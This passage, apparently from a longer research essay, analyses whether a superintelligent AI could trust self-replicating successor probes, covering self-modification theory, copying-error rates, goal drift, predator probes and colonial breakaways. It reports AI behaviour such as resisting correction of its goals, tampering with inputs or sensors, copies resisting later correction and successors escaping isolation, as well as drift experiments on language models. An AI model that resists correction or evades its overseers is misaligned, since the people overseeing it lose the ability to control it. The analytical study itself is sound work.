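The proofs so far concern whether an agent can trust a later reasoner. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent would want to change its own goals. The paper represents those goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to how good each course of events is, and lets the agent replace that function or its way of choosing actions at any time. The result depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

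| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Whose later choices it predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Makes no difference | Adopts a utility function that every outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Those of its present self | Is indifferent to changing itself and may do damage by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | Those of its modified self | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present standards |

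Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. A certain command will give it a utility function that always returns the maximum score. The hedonistic agent enters the command and then has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent may enter it too, because it assumes the change won't affect how it chooses moves. The realistic agent doesn't enter it, because it sees that its altered self would lose games, which is bad by its current utility function.

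Goal-content integrity is therefore a property of realistic agents rather than of intelligent agents in general. An ignorant parent AI might launch probes without considering that their goals could change. A hedonistic one could get the maximum score without acquiring any stars, although it might still want resources to protect itself. Only a realistic agent would fear its successors, because it both foresees that their goals could change and cares about its present goals.

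The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent begins with the best possible policy and knows what each modification would do. It also assumes that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about the outside world depend on what modifications it has made. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of such an agent "nearly tautological" and identify learning about the effects of modifications as an important next step. Learning those effects is most of the problem for a parent AI. The theorem implies that the parent would not knowingly choose a disloyal successor, but it does not imply that the parent could recognize one.

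A realistic agent with the wrong goals resists its builders' attempts to correct them. It may rewrite itself to stop learning if learning would change its utility function, and it may stop exploring if exploration lowers the utility it expects. The theorem also does not rule out the agent tampering with its inputs, such as by altering the chess program to report victories that never happened.

### Evidence in place of proof

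Real agents rarely demand proofs. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that AI's recent success came from replacing logic-based systems with statistical learning, and that has remained true. A superintelligence built that way might judge its successors as engineers judge bridges, using theory, testing and a margin for error. The decision models showed that a parent may be willing to launch a successor with far less than certainty.

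In comments that Open Philanthropy published, a MIRI researcher explained that the AI systems MIRI's researchers had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than humans do. The researchers used logic as a tool for studying the problem. On this view, the obstacle matters as a sign that nobody had a good account of how any reasoner can justifiably trust another that is equally capable.

A better argument for wanting proofs is that even risks small enough to satisfy a careful engineer for a single machine might add up over many generations. If each of 10,000 generations had an independent one-in-a-million chance of turning disloyal, the last would still be loyal with a probability of 99 percent. If the chance per generation were one in 10,000, that probability would fall to 37 percent, and if it were one in 1,000, to about 0.0045 percent.

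But doubt about whether *T* is sound doesn't accumulate in this way. If *T* is sound, it is sound for every generation, so a parent that is 99.9999 percent confident of this takes the risk once, not 10,000 times. The faults that do accumulate are mostly physical or arise from what each probe learns. A proof about the original program wouldn't remove them, because the proof applies to a machine only if the machine runs the program correctly and the world fits the proof's assumptions.

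The parent faces the Löbian obstacle even if it never sends out a copy. It can't prove in *T* that its own future reasoning in *T* will be sound, just as it can't prove this about a copy. An AI that required such a proof before relying on its later reasoning could hardly continue to plan, so a working superintelligence must already trust that reasoning on other grounds. Those grounds would apply equally to the logic of an exact copy, but not to any goals the copy might later develop.

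Löb's theorem implies that an agent can't approve a successor that reasons as it does if it insists on first proving, in their shared system, that everything the system proves is true. The restriction is narrow, and weaker systems, the constructions with κ and probabilistic reasoning all relax that demand. The positive theorems are limited in a different way, because they begin with an exact statement of the agent's goal, and an AI that can't read its own goals couldn't provide one.

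## Calculations of copying errors in self-replicating probes

A proof about a probe's program applies only to machines that run that program. Each generation copies both the program and the factory that does the copying, so a parent AI needs to know how often copies will contain errors. Scientists have argued about this since the early 1980s. The calculations give strong reason to expect that stored data can be copied accurately. They give less assurance about the factory, and they hardly apply to goals.

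### The dispute between Tipler and Sagan

According to Wiley, Tipler himself raised the possibility in 1980 that probes might mutate and reproduce in ways nobody intended. But Tipler pointed out that engineers, unlike evolution, can foresee faulty reproduction and build in restrictions on it. Wiley adds that a mutated probe could be made stillborn, perhaps with just a checksum, a short value computed from the whole design.

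*Physics Today* printed *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a collection of readers' letters, in March 1982. In it, Gregory Benford, a physicist at the University of California, Irvine, argued that no template can guarantee exact reproduction and that cosmic rays would steadily alter the probes. One might return and destroy its makers' biosphere, and others might compete with the makers for raw materials if the makers tried to expand. Benford expected a wise society to keep its probes within a few hundred parsecs of home, or roughly a thousand light-years. Three other readers, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, argued that an infallible machine would need infinite energy.

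Sagan and Newman went further in 1983, when they argued that a prudent civilization would not build self-replicating probes, because a mutant might wipe out the home world or escape every limit on its numbers and turn all the matter in the Galaxy into copies of itself. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, gives their figures as about 10⁴⁷ probes within 150 generations, after which the probes would cannibalize each other. Unlimited doubling does quickly lead to absurd numbers. Starting from one, Freitas's 443-tonne seeds would outweigh 100 billion suns after 119 doublings.

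In a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books, Tipler was still objecting, on different grounds, to the idea that an advanced civilization would stop intelligent machines from spreading. He held that such a machine is a person, and that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction because of what their body is made of. This view is hard to reconcile with building restrictions into probes, but a parent AI that cared only about its own goals would have no moral objection to such restrictions.

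Sagan and Newman's argument holds only if the risk of a runaway probe remains too high after the builders have done everything they can to reduce it.

### Wiley's comparison with cancer

Wiley thinks engineers could reduce the risk to almost nothing. Each bit in a computer's working memory is a small electric charge that leaks away, so the computer must keep rewriting it. Computers around the world do this constantly for billions of bits each, yet errors that escape both detection and correction are extremely rare.

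Wiley also compares probes with living cells. Filling the Galaxy takes about 10¹¹ replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never develop a malignant tumor. He concludes that even without careful engineering, the risk of a cancerous probe arising anywhere in the Galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

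Wiley's estimate assumes that building a probe is no riskier than dividing a cell. The lifetime risk of cancer in a rich country is roughly 40 percent, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ cancers per cell division. At the same rate, 10¹¹ replications would carry a total risk of about 1 in 200,000, as Wiley says. But nobody knows the rate for probes. If a replication were 100,000 times as likely to go wrong as a cell division, the chance of failure would be only 5 in a trillion each time, but the risk over the whole expansion would be 40 percent, the same as a person's lifetime risk of cancer.

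There is little reason to expect the two rates to match. Natural selection has improved animals' defenses against tumors over hundreds of millions of years, as a great many animals died. A parent AI can rehearse, but it can't risk learning from a real runaway. It can, though, design its safeguards deliberately, which evolution never could. The comparison is good evidence that self-copying systems can achieve very low failure rates, but the parent can't use it to determine the rate for its own probes.

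### Kowald's error catastrophe

In *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (2016), Axel Kowald, who worked on aging at Newcastle University, described a problem that a checksum can't detect. He started from ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they build parts of other ribosomes, and an inaccurate one can produce even less accurate successors. Biologists who modelled this found that the error rate settles at a stable level if ribosomes are accurate enough. Below that threshold of accuracy, the error rate rises from generation to generation until the cell can no longer make working proteins, which is called an error catastrophe. Living cells normally stay above the threshold.

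A probe's machines for cutting, weighing and welding must also build their own replacements. A lineage could therefore wear out "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. Kowald illustrates this with a toy model in which each generation works 5 percent less well than the one before, so that after *n* generations a probe's level of function is

*S*(*n*) = 0.95ⁿ.

Replication also slows as function declines, and it stops when function falls below 10 percent, at generation 45. If stars are 5 light-years apart, the expansion cannot go beyond 225 light-years. Probes that travel at a hundredth of the speed of light cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years, but the next 100 take another 114,000 years.

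The model can't show that this would happen, because it assumes a loss in every generation, and any constant loss eventually ends the line. Kowald accepts that builders could avoid the catastrophe but argues that they would have no reason to. Mortal builders want results within their own lifetimes, which he puts at a few thousand years at most, and higher accuracy makes replication slower, so they would choose a fast probe that wears out after visiting the nearer stars.

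A superintelligence that expects to last for millions of years has no such reason to hurry. If it fears rivals, however, it might choose a probe that wears out for the opposite reason to Kowald's builders, because a lineage that decays before it gets far is less of a threat. In Kowald's catastrophe, the probes fail to spread far, but they take nothing from their maker.

Whether physical errors accumulate depends on how much of its inaccuracy a factory passes on. Suppose that each factory passes on half of its misalignment and adds a new error of one micrometer. The misalignment levels off at two micrometers. If each factory instead passes on 110 percent of its misalignment, the misalignment reaches about 0.7 millimeters after 45 generations and keeps growing. A factory can avoid passing on its misalignment by measuring its work against something it didn't make, such as the wavelength of light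 from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star.

The blogger sgeos (2026) points out in *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* that redundancy can correct data errors, which are discrete, but that physical errors are often gradual and call for measurement, feedback and testing. Ellery's 2022 paper missed this distinction. It described Kowald's catastrophe as a build-up of mutations and proposed error-correcting codes, which can't realign a lathe. In 2025 Ellery improved on this answer by adding that precision measurement and calibration could keep manufacturing accurate across generations.

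### Correcting errors in the design

Error-correcting codes protect a probe's stored design against copying errors. Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* discusses several, the simplest of which stores multiple copies of the design and takes a majority vote on each bit.

A design of 10¹⁶ bits would be about 150 times the size of the file that Sable steals in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. If copying gets one bit in a trillion wrong (an error rate *p* of 10⁻¹²), a single copy will contain about 10,000 errors. With three copies, a majority vote on each bit fails only if at least two copies have that bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3*p*². With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the probability is about 10*p*³.

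| Stored copies | Chance that a given bit is wrong after the vote | Expected wrong bits per probe | Expected faulty probes in 10¹¹ replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹² | 10,000 | Practically all |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3,000 |
| 5 | 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁸ |

Going from three copies to five takes two-thirds more memory and reduces the expected number of faulty probes by a factor of 300 billion. A parent AI doesn't need perfect copying, even if the Nadjs are right that perfection would require infinite energy. As Ellery and Eiben point out, the resources needed for error correction grow only linearly while the error rate falls exponentially.

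The probes have to repeat the vote in every generation. If they kept three separate copies for 37 generations and compared them only at the end, errors would build up in each copy, and about 4 million of the 10¹¹ probes would be faulty instead of 3,000.

Ellery and Eiben call simple repetition highly inefficient. Other codes add a few check bits whose values depend on the data. A Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven. Reed-Solomon codes can repair a burst of neighboring errors, and spacecraft often combine them with a second code. Ellery and Eiben recommend layers of such codes on top of perhaps five stored copies, like the five computers on the Space Shuttle. They say that space systems routinely achieve an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per bit and that 10⁻¹⁵ would be desirable for self-replicating machines. At that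 rate, a design of 10¹⁶ bits would still have about ten errors per copy, so a large mind needs more protection than the small machines they were planning for the Moon.

A checksum can catch errors that the vote misses. With a 256-bit checksum, a randomly altered design has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original's checksum. Parent probes could therefore expect to detect all 3,000 faulty designs in the three-copy case, discard them and copy again. A checksum alone would be useless here, because nearly every copy would contain thousands of errors and fail the check.

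Most faulty probes would probably not be dangerous even if nobody caught them. To become a rival, a faulty probe would have to keep nearly all of its abilities while losing its loyalty, or at least the limits on its reproduction. Ellery expects a random change to break such a machine rather than improve it. In Avida, a computer world in which programs copy themselves and evolve, a program can be unable to evolve because every mutation stops it from replicating. A parent AI could try to make its probes brittle in this way.

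### Faults that the copies share

The voting figures assume that errors occur independently in each stored copy. Suppose instead that one error in a billion affects the same bit in every copy, perhaps because the reading head misreads a certain pattern. Each probe then has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of a shared error, and 10¹¹ replications produce about a million faulty probes. Storing five copies is no better than storing three against these errors, because all the copies give the same wrong value. The expected number of faulty probes would fall below one only if fewer than one error in 10¹⁵ were shared.

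A checksum computed before the fault occurred would still detect a shared error if the checking hardware works. It can't detect a mistake in the parent's original design, because a flawed design still matches its own checksum. It also offers little protection against a probe that alters its offspring on purpose, since the probe can compute a new checksum. The parent could use a digital signature, which a probe can verify but can't forge. But a probe that builds its offspring from raw rock could build them without the instruction to verify anything.

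Safeguards can also fail in ways that create the danger they were meant to prevent. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes limiting the number of generations with a mechanism modelled on the chromosome caps that shorten each time a cell divides, until it stops dividing. Each probe would have a tail of blank memory cells and would physically remove one before each replication. When the tail ran out, the line would end. Ellery considers this reliable if each probe builds one offspring per generation. If it builds two, it needs a second counter, and a fault in that counter could let it reproduce without limit, much as cancer cells do when they rebuild their chromosome caps. As a last defense, a stored computer virus would disable the neural networks of any probe that started on a third offspring.

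Ellery favors magnetic memory of the type that flew on Apollo, because it resists radiation. In its densest form, with the program woven into the wiring, it holds about 2.5 million bits per cubic meter, so one copy of the 10¹⁶-bit design would fill four cubic kilometers. This memory could suit a simple probe with a small program, but a parent sending a copy of its own mind would need denser memory and other ways to protect it from radiation.

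### Many copies and long lineages

The number of replications needed to fill the Galaxy is much larger than the number of generations between the first probe and the last. If the population doubles each generation, it passes 10¹¹ after 37 generations. Ellery's figure of 24 generations is lower because his probes survive after building two offspring, so the population triples each generation.

But probes also have to travel. If they spread in hops of 5 to 10 light-years, a lineage that crosses the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years goes through 10,000 to 20,000 generations. Small risks in each generation add up over 10,000 generations, as discussed in the case for wanting proofs, but matter far less over 37 (see the table).

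| Chance of drift per generation | Lineages still intact after 37 generations | Lineages still intact after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.6% | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 99.996% | 99% |

The acceptable drift rate depends on the parent AI's goal. If it mainly wants most of its probes to stay loyal, a rate of one in a million per replication is low enough, even for the long lineages. If it wants to prevent even a single runaway, which was Sagan and Newman's concern, the acceptable rate depends on the total number of replications. To be 99 percent confident that none of the 10¹¹ replications would produce a runaway, the parent would need a rate of about 1 in 10 trillion.

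A patient parent could also choose shorter lineages. If every probe built about 4,650 offspring and sent them across long distances, three generations could reach 10¹¹ stars. A factory on Freitas's schedule would need 2.3 million years to build that many offspring, and the whole expansion would take roughly ten million years at the speed of his probe, a tiny fraction of the Galaxy's age. The parent could build and inspect the first generation at home, leaving only two generations of copying out of its sight. But an undetected fault in one first-generation probe could spread to more than 20 million stars, and the longer flights would expose each stored design to more radiation.

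The parent can use the error rate of its memory and the strength of its error-correcting codes to estimate how fast a stored design will drift. It has no comparable way to calculate how often a mind that learns will change its goals. Wiley suggests dismissing the fear of cancerous probes unless one can imagine the same thing happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the Galaxy. Such explorers probably wouldn't turn into a plague, but after a few centuries they might well stop working for the people who sent them, even without any genetic mutation.

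In the same way, a probe's goals could change while its stored design still matched the original bit for bit. Ellery's read-only control system is meant to prevent this, but he and Eiben acknowledge that manufactured circuits vary slightly, so each neural network needs some adjustment to suit its own hardware. A probe that learns could instead pass only the original design to its offspring, so that changes would not accumulate across generations. But its goals might already have changed by the time it decided whether to do so.

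## What happens to probes' goals after launch

A probe can launch with an exact copy of the parent AI's goals and still end up working against the parent. It will learn things at its new star that the parent never knew, and it may have to decide what its goals mean in situations neither of them foresaw. If it decides badly, the parent won't find out until years or centuries later.

### Learning and reinterpretation

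New knowledge can bring two copies into conflict even if their goals stay the same. Suppose a parent and its copy both want as many paperclips as possible to exist, and the copy invents a factory that makes twice as many clips from the same metal. If the copy thinks the parent will keep using the old method, it has a reason to take the parent's metal. It can avoid this conflict by sending the parent the design. A disagreement about what counts as a paperclip is harder to settle. A parent that has only made clips for offices may never have considered whether a clip too large to hold paper would count. If copies at two stars decide this differently, each will think the other is wasting metal.

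*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a severe form of this problem, the "ontological crisis". An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains, and its goals usually refer to things in that model. If the agent adopts a better model in which those things don't appear, it no longer knows what its goal requires. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to reinterpret its goal before it can plan. A superintelligence would know quantum physics before it launched its probes, but it couldn't know what they would discover over the next million years.

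De Blanc also proposed a way for an agent to translate its goal from an old model of the world to a new one. The agent looks for maps between the two models, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. It then values each new state according to the old states that correspond to it. He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and discovers that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand there. It matched the new middle square about equally with each of the two old middle squares.

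The method worked well here because the goal referred to a landmark that exists in both models. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. His program started each search from random values and found several different solutions. Two copies of one mind could therefore make the same discovery and end up with different goals, unless the parent had fixed every detail of the translation method in advance.

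An agent can avoid ontological crises if its goal refers only to its own sensor readings, because these don't depend on its model of the world. But de Blanc objects that such an agent may manipulate the readings. A parent that gave its probes this kind of goal might fill the Galaxy with machines that feed their own sensors images of paperclips instead of making paperclips.

### How late correction comes

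The parent could tell its copies to report any discovery that affects their goals and wait for instructions. This would work only for nearby copies. Wiley counts 52 stars within 15 light-years of Earth, so a parent on Earth that wanted to answer every question within 30 years could supervise copies at only those 52 of the Galaxy's 100 billion stars.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that communication delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and that delays of years or decades between nearby stars are comparable to those in ancient empires. He expects serious consequences only from delays of millennia or more. But a digital mind can change much more than a provincial governor while it waits for a reply. If it is five light-years away and runs at 50 times human speed, the ten-year wait gives it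 the equivalent of 500 years to think.

A copy that has settled on a new interpretation of its goals may resist correction. The parent therefore has to persuade its copies before launch to accept later corrections, and hope that they still agree when a correction arrives.

### Probes that prey on other probes

Some scientists have suggested that drift would limit itself because altered probes would attack the rest. Chyba and Hand (2005), in a review of astrobiology, asked why evolving self-replicating machines would not come to eat one another. A finished probe contains refined metal and working parts, so taking one apart might be easier than mining an asteroid. The resulting food chain would slow the probes' population growth and their spread through the Galaxy. Chyba and Hand discussed this idea in one paragraph without modeling it, and conceded that it would be hard to choose a model's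 numbers with any confidence.

Wiley replied that predators would have to catch their prey. Animals on Earth rest and sleep, and they don't spend their lives moving outward from a single point, as probes do. Other probes can hardly intercept a probe travelling between stars at full speed, so predators would have to attack while their prey stopped to replicate. But the predators must stop to replicate too. A line of predators that replicated less often might overtake the original probes in one direction, but the expansion would continue in all the others.

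Wiley thinks predators would at most leave a "shadow", a region behind them that the original probes never reach. If predators arose in enough places around the home star, they could enclose the expansion completely. Wiley doubts that so many mutations would occur, given how reliably engineers can copy data, and adds that several enclosed civilizations could still fill the Galaxy together. But predators that can't catch the outer probes could still move inward, toward the parent AI's home star, which can't move out of their way.

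Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, built a model of the kind that Chyba and Hand had left out. He placed 500 stars between about 23,000 and 33,000 light-years from the center of the Galaxy, linked neighboring stars into a network, and used the Lotka-Volterra equations, the standard mathematical model of predators and prey. In words, the equations for each star are:

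change in prey = births − prey eaten − departures + arrivals

change in predators = births from eating prey − deaths − departures + arrivals

The number of prey eaten depends on the size of both populations, and prey births slow as the prey population nears the maximum a star can support, which Forgan set at 20,000. He started with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators at a single star. In the basic simulation, the two populations rose and fell in cycles of about nine million years, and the swings shrank until both became steady. When growth rates differed from star to star, the totals kept fluctuating. The prey survived in large numbers in every simulation.

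With the basic settings, Forgan's equations imply about 1,000 prey probes and 430 predator probes at each star in the long run. Predation keeps the prey to a twentieth of the number each star could support, but that many probes at every star is still far too many to explain why nobody has seen one. The model assumes that raw materials never run out and that the stars don't move, and its birth and death rates are illustrative.

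Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, pointed out that Forgan's predators starve when they have no prey. A mutant probe could probably still mine asteroids. They therefore added a term for predators that replicate from raw material and another for original probes that mutate into predators. In their main example, measured against the originals' replication rate, predators replicate from raw material at 95 percent and break down at 20 percent, while originals mutate at 1 percent. When the model starts with 300 of each type, the originals soon die out, and the predators then multiply about as fast as the originals would have without mutation.

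A single mutation event is enough for this result, as long as the mutants can replicate from raw material faster than they break down. Chen and colleagues expect new mutants to replace the old ones repeatedly in the same way, and they conclude that mutation can't explain the Fermi paradox. Their model treats all the probes as one population in one place, so it doesn't address Wiley's point that predators can't catch the outer probes. If both are right, the original probes keep spreading outward for a time while mutants take over the stars behind them, so drift can ruin the expansion for the parent AI without stopping it.

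Chen and colleagues also advise against programming probes to stop gathering material once they no longer recognize the original probes as their own kind. With that rule, a single fault could stop a probe from both recognizing the originals and gathering material, producing a predator that eats only the original probes. The two populations might then rise and fall together instead of growing exponentially. This is a failure if the builder wants as many probes as possible, but a parent AI that fears rivals might prefer it, because the predators couldn't fill the Galaxy without their prey.

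Drift could restart an expansion that had stopped. In a model by the physicist Geoffrey Landis, each new colony has a one-in-three chance of being the kind that founds further colonies. The expansion eventually halts when colonies that stay put surround all those that want to expand. Wiley gave each colony a small chance of changing its attitude at every step. With any chance above zero, the expansion eventually reached every site, because some colony at the edge would sooner or later start expanding again. A parent AI therefore can't rely on its probes losing interest in travel, since some of their descendants may regain it.

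### Selection at the frontier

Natural selection will favor changes in goals that help a lineage spread, even if nobody intends it to. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out how this would affect a wave of colonization. He assumed that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an empty star first keeps it. After enough time, the colonists at the leading edge will be descendants of those who kept up the highest average speed, whatever those ancestors valued, because slower colonists will find the stars they reach already taken.

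This competition continues until each leading colony founds only one successful colony on average. If each founded two, a lineage could accept slower growth in order to launch its probes sooner or send them farther, and so pull ahead of the rest. At one successor per colony, it has no growth left to trade for speed. A colony may still launch an enormous number of probes, nearly all of which die on the way. It would also value tough probes very highly. In Hanson's calculation, a thousand probes that can penetrate four times as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

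A probe at the frontier that stopped to turn asteroids into paperclips would fall behind. Ćirković similarly argues that an AI that wanted as many spaceships as possible would easily win any conflict with an AI that wanted paperclips, if both started with the same resources, and would be far more likely to fill the universe with its values.

Selection requires variation. If all the parent's probes keep the same design and goals, none will be faster than the others. But a lineage that was even slightly faster could come to hold a large stretch of the frontier. On a flat frontier, a lineage that travels 1 percent faster than the rest also spreads sideways in both directions, at about 14 percent of the frontier's speed. By the time the frontier had advanced 50,000 light-years, this lineage would hold a stretch about 14,000 light-years wide. A lineage that was 10 percent faster would hold a stretch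 about 46,000 light-years wide.

Loyal probes could defend themselves by copying their competitors. A probe that wants paperclips can travel as fast as one that wants only to travel, and put off making paperclips until there are no more stars to claim. AI safety researchers call this idea the strategy-stealing assumption. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested that it might fail against "locust-like" values, which favor consuming resources and expanding as quickly as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An AI that wanted paperclips couldn't copy this strategy without destroying the material it needed to make them.

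Locusts would gain little speed from burning all the energy available at a star if a voyage requires only a tiny fraction of it. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk also estimated a chance of about 80 percent that defenders have the advantage in space. If they do, locusts couldn't easily take stars that others had already claimed, although they could still reach unclaimed ones first.

### Why hard alignment favors the indifferent

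A lineage that postpones making paperclips has to keep wanting them for the whole journey. An AI that cares about preserving that goal must check each new design before using it. An AI that is happy for any successor to flourish can skip the checks, try risky designs and launch immediately. The harder successor alignment is, the greater this advantage. Some writers on AI risk conclude that competition may keep shaping values indefinitely, because no AI could lock in its own values without falling behind those that didn't try.

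*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* describes an extreme scenario in which AIs that replicate quickly and compete for scarce resources lose whatever values their makers gave them, until they all want only power and reproduction.

But selection also favors some fidelity. If an AI's successors are nothing like it, few of its descendants will share its carelessness, so the most successful lineages may be those that allow some changes and prevent others. Exact copying is also quick, and an AI that reuses one design has little to check. Indifference to successors helps most when new designs are much better than old ones. Hanson's model assumes that technology has stopped improving, which he thinks is plausible once a civilization knows the laws of physics well and has explored most possible designs. Under those conditions, a careful lineage with a proven design might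 fall only slightly behind a reckless one.

Indifference would probably help most at the start. An AI that spends a million years on alignment research loses almost nothing if it is alone. But in that time, a reckless AI elsewhere in the Galaxy could cross it at a tenth of the speed of light and claim nearly every star. If only some builders are careful, the careless ones will found most of the lineages that exist later.

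### Forbidding colonies to keep control

A parent AI might decide that the only way to prevent all this is to have no distant successors. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts humans may reach the same conclusion. He expects that within a few centuries a strong world government could manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo this by changing the rules locally, and they would lower the status of the people in charge, who would therefore want to control the colonies tightly or forbid them.

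Distance makes tight control very hard. A reader of Hanson's post asked why a governor and garrison 25 light-years away would keep obeying orders when reinforcements would take generations to arrive. Hanson also points out that one breakaway colony can undo the success of controlling all the others, because it can expand without limit. If each colony had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking away for good, the chance of keeping them all would be about 50 percent with 700 colonies and less than 0.01 percent with 10,000. A ban on colonization would be safer, at least until an expanding civilization arrived from elsewhere. Hanson thinks that might be a billion years away, too far off to matter much compared with more immediate concerns.

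Forgan doubts that any civilization could enforce such a ban, because civilizations are rarely united and a small group with advanced technology could build a self-replicating probe in secret. This objection is weaker for a superintelligence that controls its whole star system. A single mind has no dissidents, and if the superintelligence consists of millions of copies, any of them could dissent, but they are close enough to watch one another.

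Human history suggests that distant colonies often break away but rarely conquer the country that founded them. Letters from London took a month or two to reach Britain's American colonies, and thirteen of those colonies declared independence 169 years after the founding of Jamestown. Most of Spain's colonies on the American mainland followed within fifty years. In ancient Greece, Corcyra fought sea battles against Corinth, its mother city. But Carthage went on sending offerings to Tyre for centuries, even after becoming the more powerful city.

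If probes behaved like past colonies, the parent AI would often lose the stars but keep its home. That would make launching much more attractive to an AI that mainly fears for its home system. Founders can also benefit from colonies they no longer control. Britain's language and much of its law spread across North America after it lost the Revolutionary War, and a parent AI might gain something from successors that kept part of its goals. But the thirteen colonies could not have conquered Britain in 1776, whereas a breakaway fleet might control thousands of stars and be strong enough to conquer the home system.

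### War between diverging colonies

Other writers expect the colonies to fight. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), argued that settlements in space would grow apart from Earth and from each other, and that technology for moving asteroids could also be used to bombard planets. The philosopher Émile Torres made a similar argument about other stars in 2018. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a blog post that sets out Torres's reasoning, explains that it starts from Hobbes's view that people fight over resources, out of fear and for reputation unless a strong ruler keeps the peace. Torres thinks that no ruler could do this across space, for three reasons:

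- Colonists would evolve into separate species that might not understand each other's emotions.
- Messages would take too long for shared institutions to work.
- Weapons could become so powerful that threats of retaliation would not reliably deter an attack.

Torres concludes that humanity should delay colonizing space for as long as possible. The blog post objects that isolation might make war less likely, since colonies that share no resources have little to fight over and no obvious reason to care about neighbors 200 light-years away. This answers the worry about resources well, at least while empty stars remain, but it is less convincing about fear. A parent AI's latest news from a copy 200 light-years away is 200 years old, and the copy's news of the parent is just as old. If each suspects the other's goals have drifted, each has a reason to strike first, even if neither's goals have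 changed.

In a reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that aggression, territoriality and favoritism toward relatives are products of natural selection that digital minds would no longer have. Such minds would have no genes to pass on or threats to escape, and could copy themselves easily and spread freely through a large Galaxy. But this is hard to reconcile with his example of the AI that wants spaceships. If some goals spread better than others, selection still operates, and it could favor digital minds that take territory by force.

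His argument about the practical difficulty of interstellar war is stronger. An attacker has to send its forces across light-years, while the defender fights at home and can destroy whatever the attacker hoped to steal. The attacker could also take any of billions of undefended stars instead. Ćirković dismisses Torres's galaxy-destroying weapons as unreasonable speculation. Just pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take at least ten million years and the energy equivalent of the mass of more than 3,000 suns.

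If defense is this much easier, a parent AI has less reason to fear for its home. But Ćirković makes an exception for opponents with very unequal technology, and a successor that kept improving itself might be far ahead of its maker. He also suggests that hostile ideas would travel more easily by transmission, for example as self-reproducing software, than by warship. A parent AI would be especially exposed to such an attack because it has to read its probes' reports to check whether they are still loyal. It could read them on an isolated computer, but a more capable successor might get around that precaution.

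### Copies of one mind and human colonists

Comparisons with human colonies probably exaggerate the risk from copies in some respects. Many colonists left home because they disagreed with its rulers, whereas a copy starts with its parent's goals. Colonists also die and are succeeded by people who may never have seen the home country, as was true of most of the Americans who rebelled against Britain, while a probe could run the same mind for the whole expansion.

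Identical minds can also coordinate without talking. A copy that wants to know how the parent would react to a discovery can restart the stored original, show it the evidence and see what it decides. If the original reasons the same way each time, copies with the same evidence should reach the same conclusion. Much of their divergence would then come from differences in what they had learned. They could reduce it by exchanging records, though records from distant copies would always be out of date.

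In other respects, copies are more dangerous than colonists. Unlike a colonist, a copy may be able to rewrite its own mind, so a small change in its goals could quickly lead to larger ones. A copy also knows how its parent thinks and where the parent's defenses are weak. And identical copies would tend to turn against their parent for the same reasons, whereas human colonies had different reasons to rebel, so Britain could lose thirteen colonies and keep Canada.

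## Experiments on goal drift and inheritance in present AI systems

Researchers have tested several steps of the argument on existing language models. They have studied whether a model keeps its goal through a long task, whether its traits pass to a model that learns from its output, how it reacts to a plan to replace it, and what it does when it can shape its successor. None of these models is superintelligent, and their developers trained them instead of engineering their goals directly. The experiments can therefore show that a mechanism such as drift is real, but not that a superintelligence could not prevent it.

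### Keeping a goal through a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The opening instructions set one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low. The models then received news articles and emails promoting a competing goal, such as profit, but no instruction to change goals. A model that put 80 percent of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure and 60 percent under pressure had a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

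All four models drifted. When the instructions only told them to maximize profit, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored worst. The drift nearly disappeared when the instructions added that profit was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore emissions. The pressure worked best when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. Some of the drift may therefore have been a return to goals learned in training that conflicted with the instructions. An exact copy of a parent AI would carry its goals in its weights, so it might not have that conflict.

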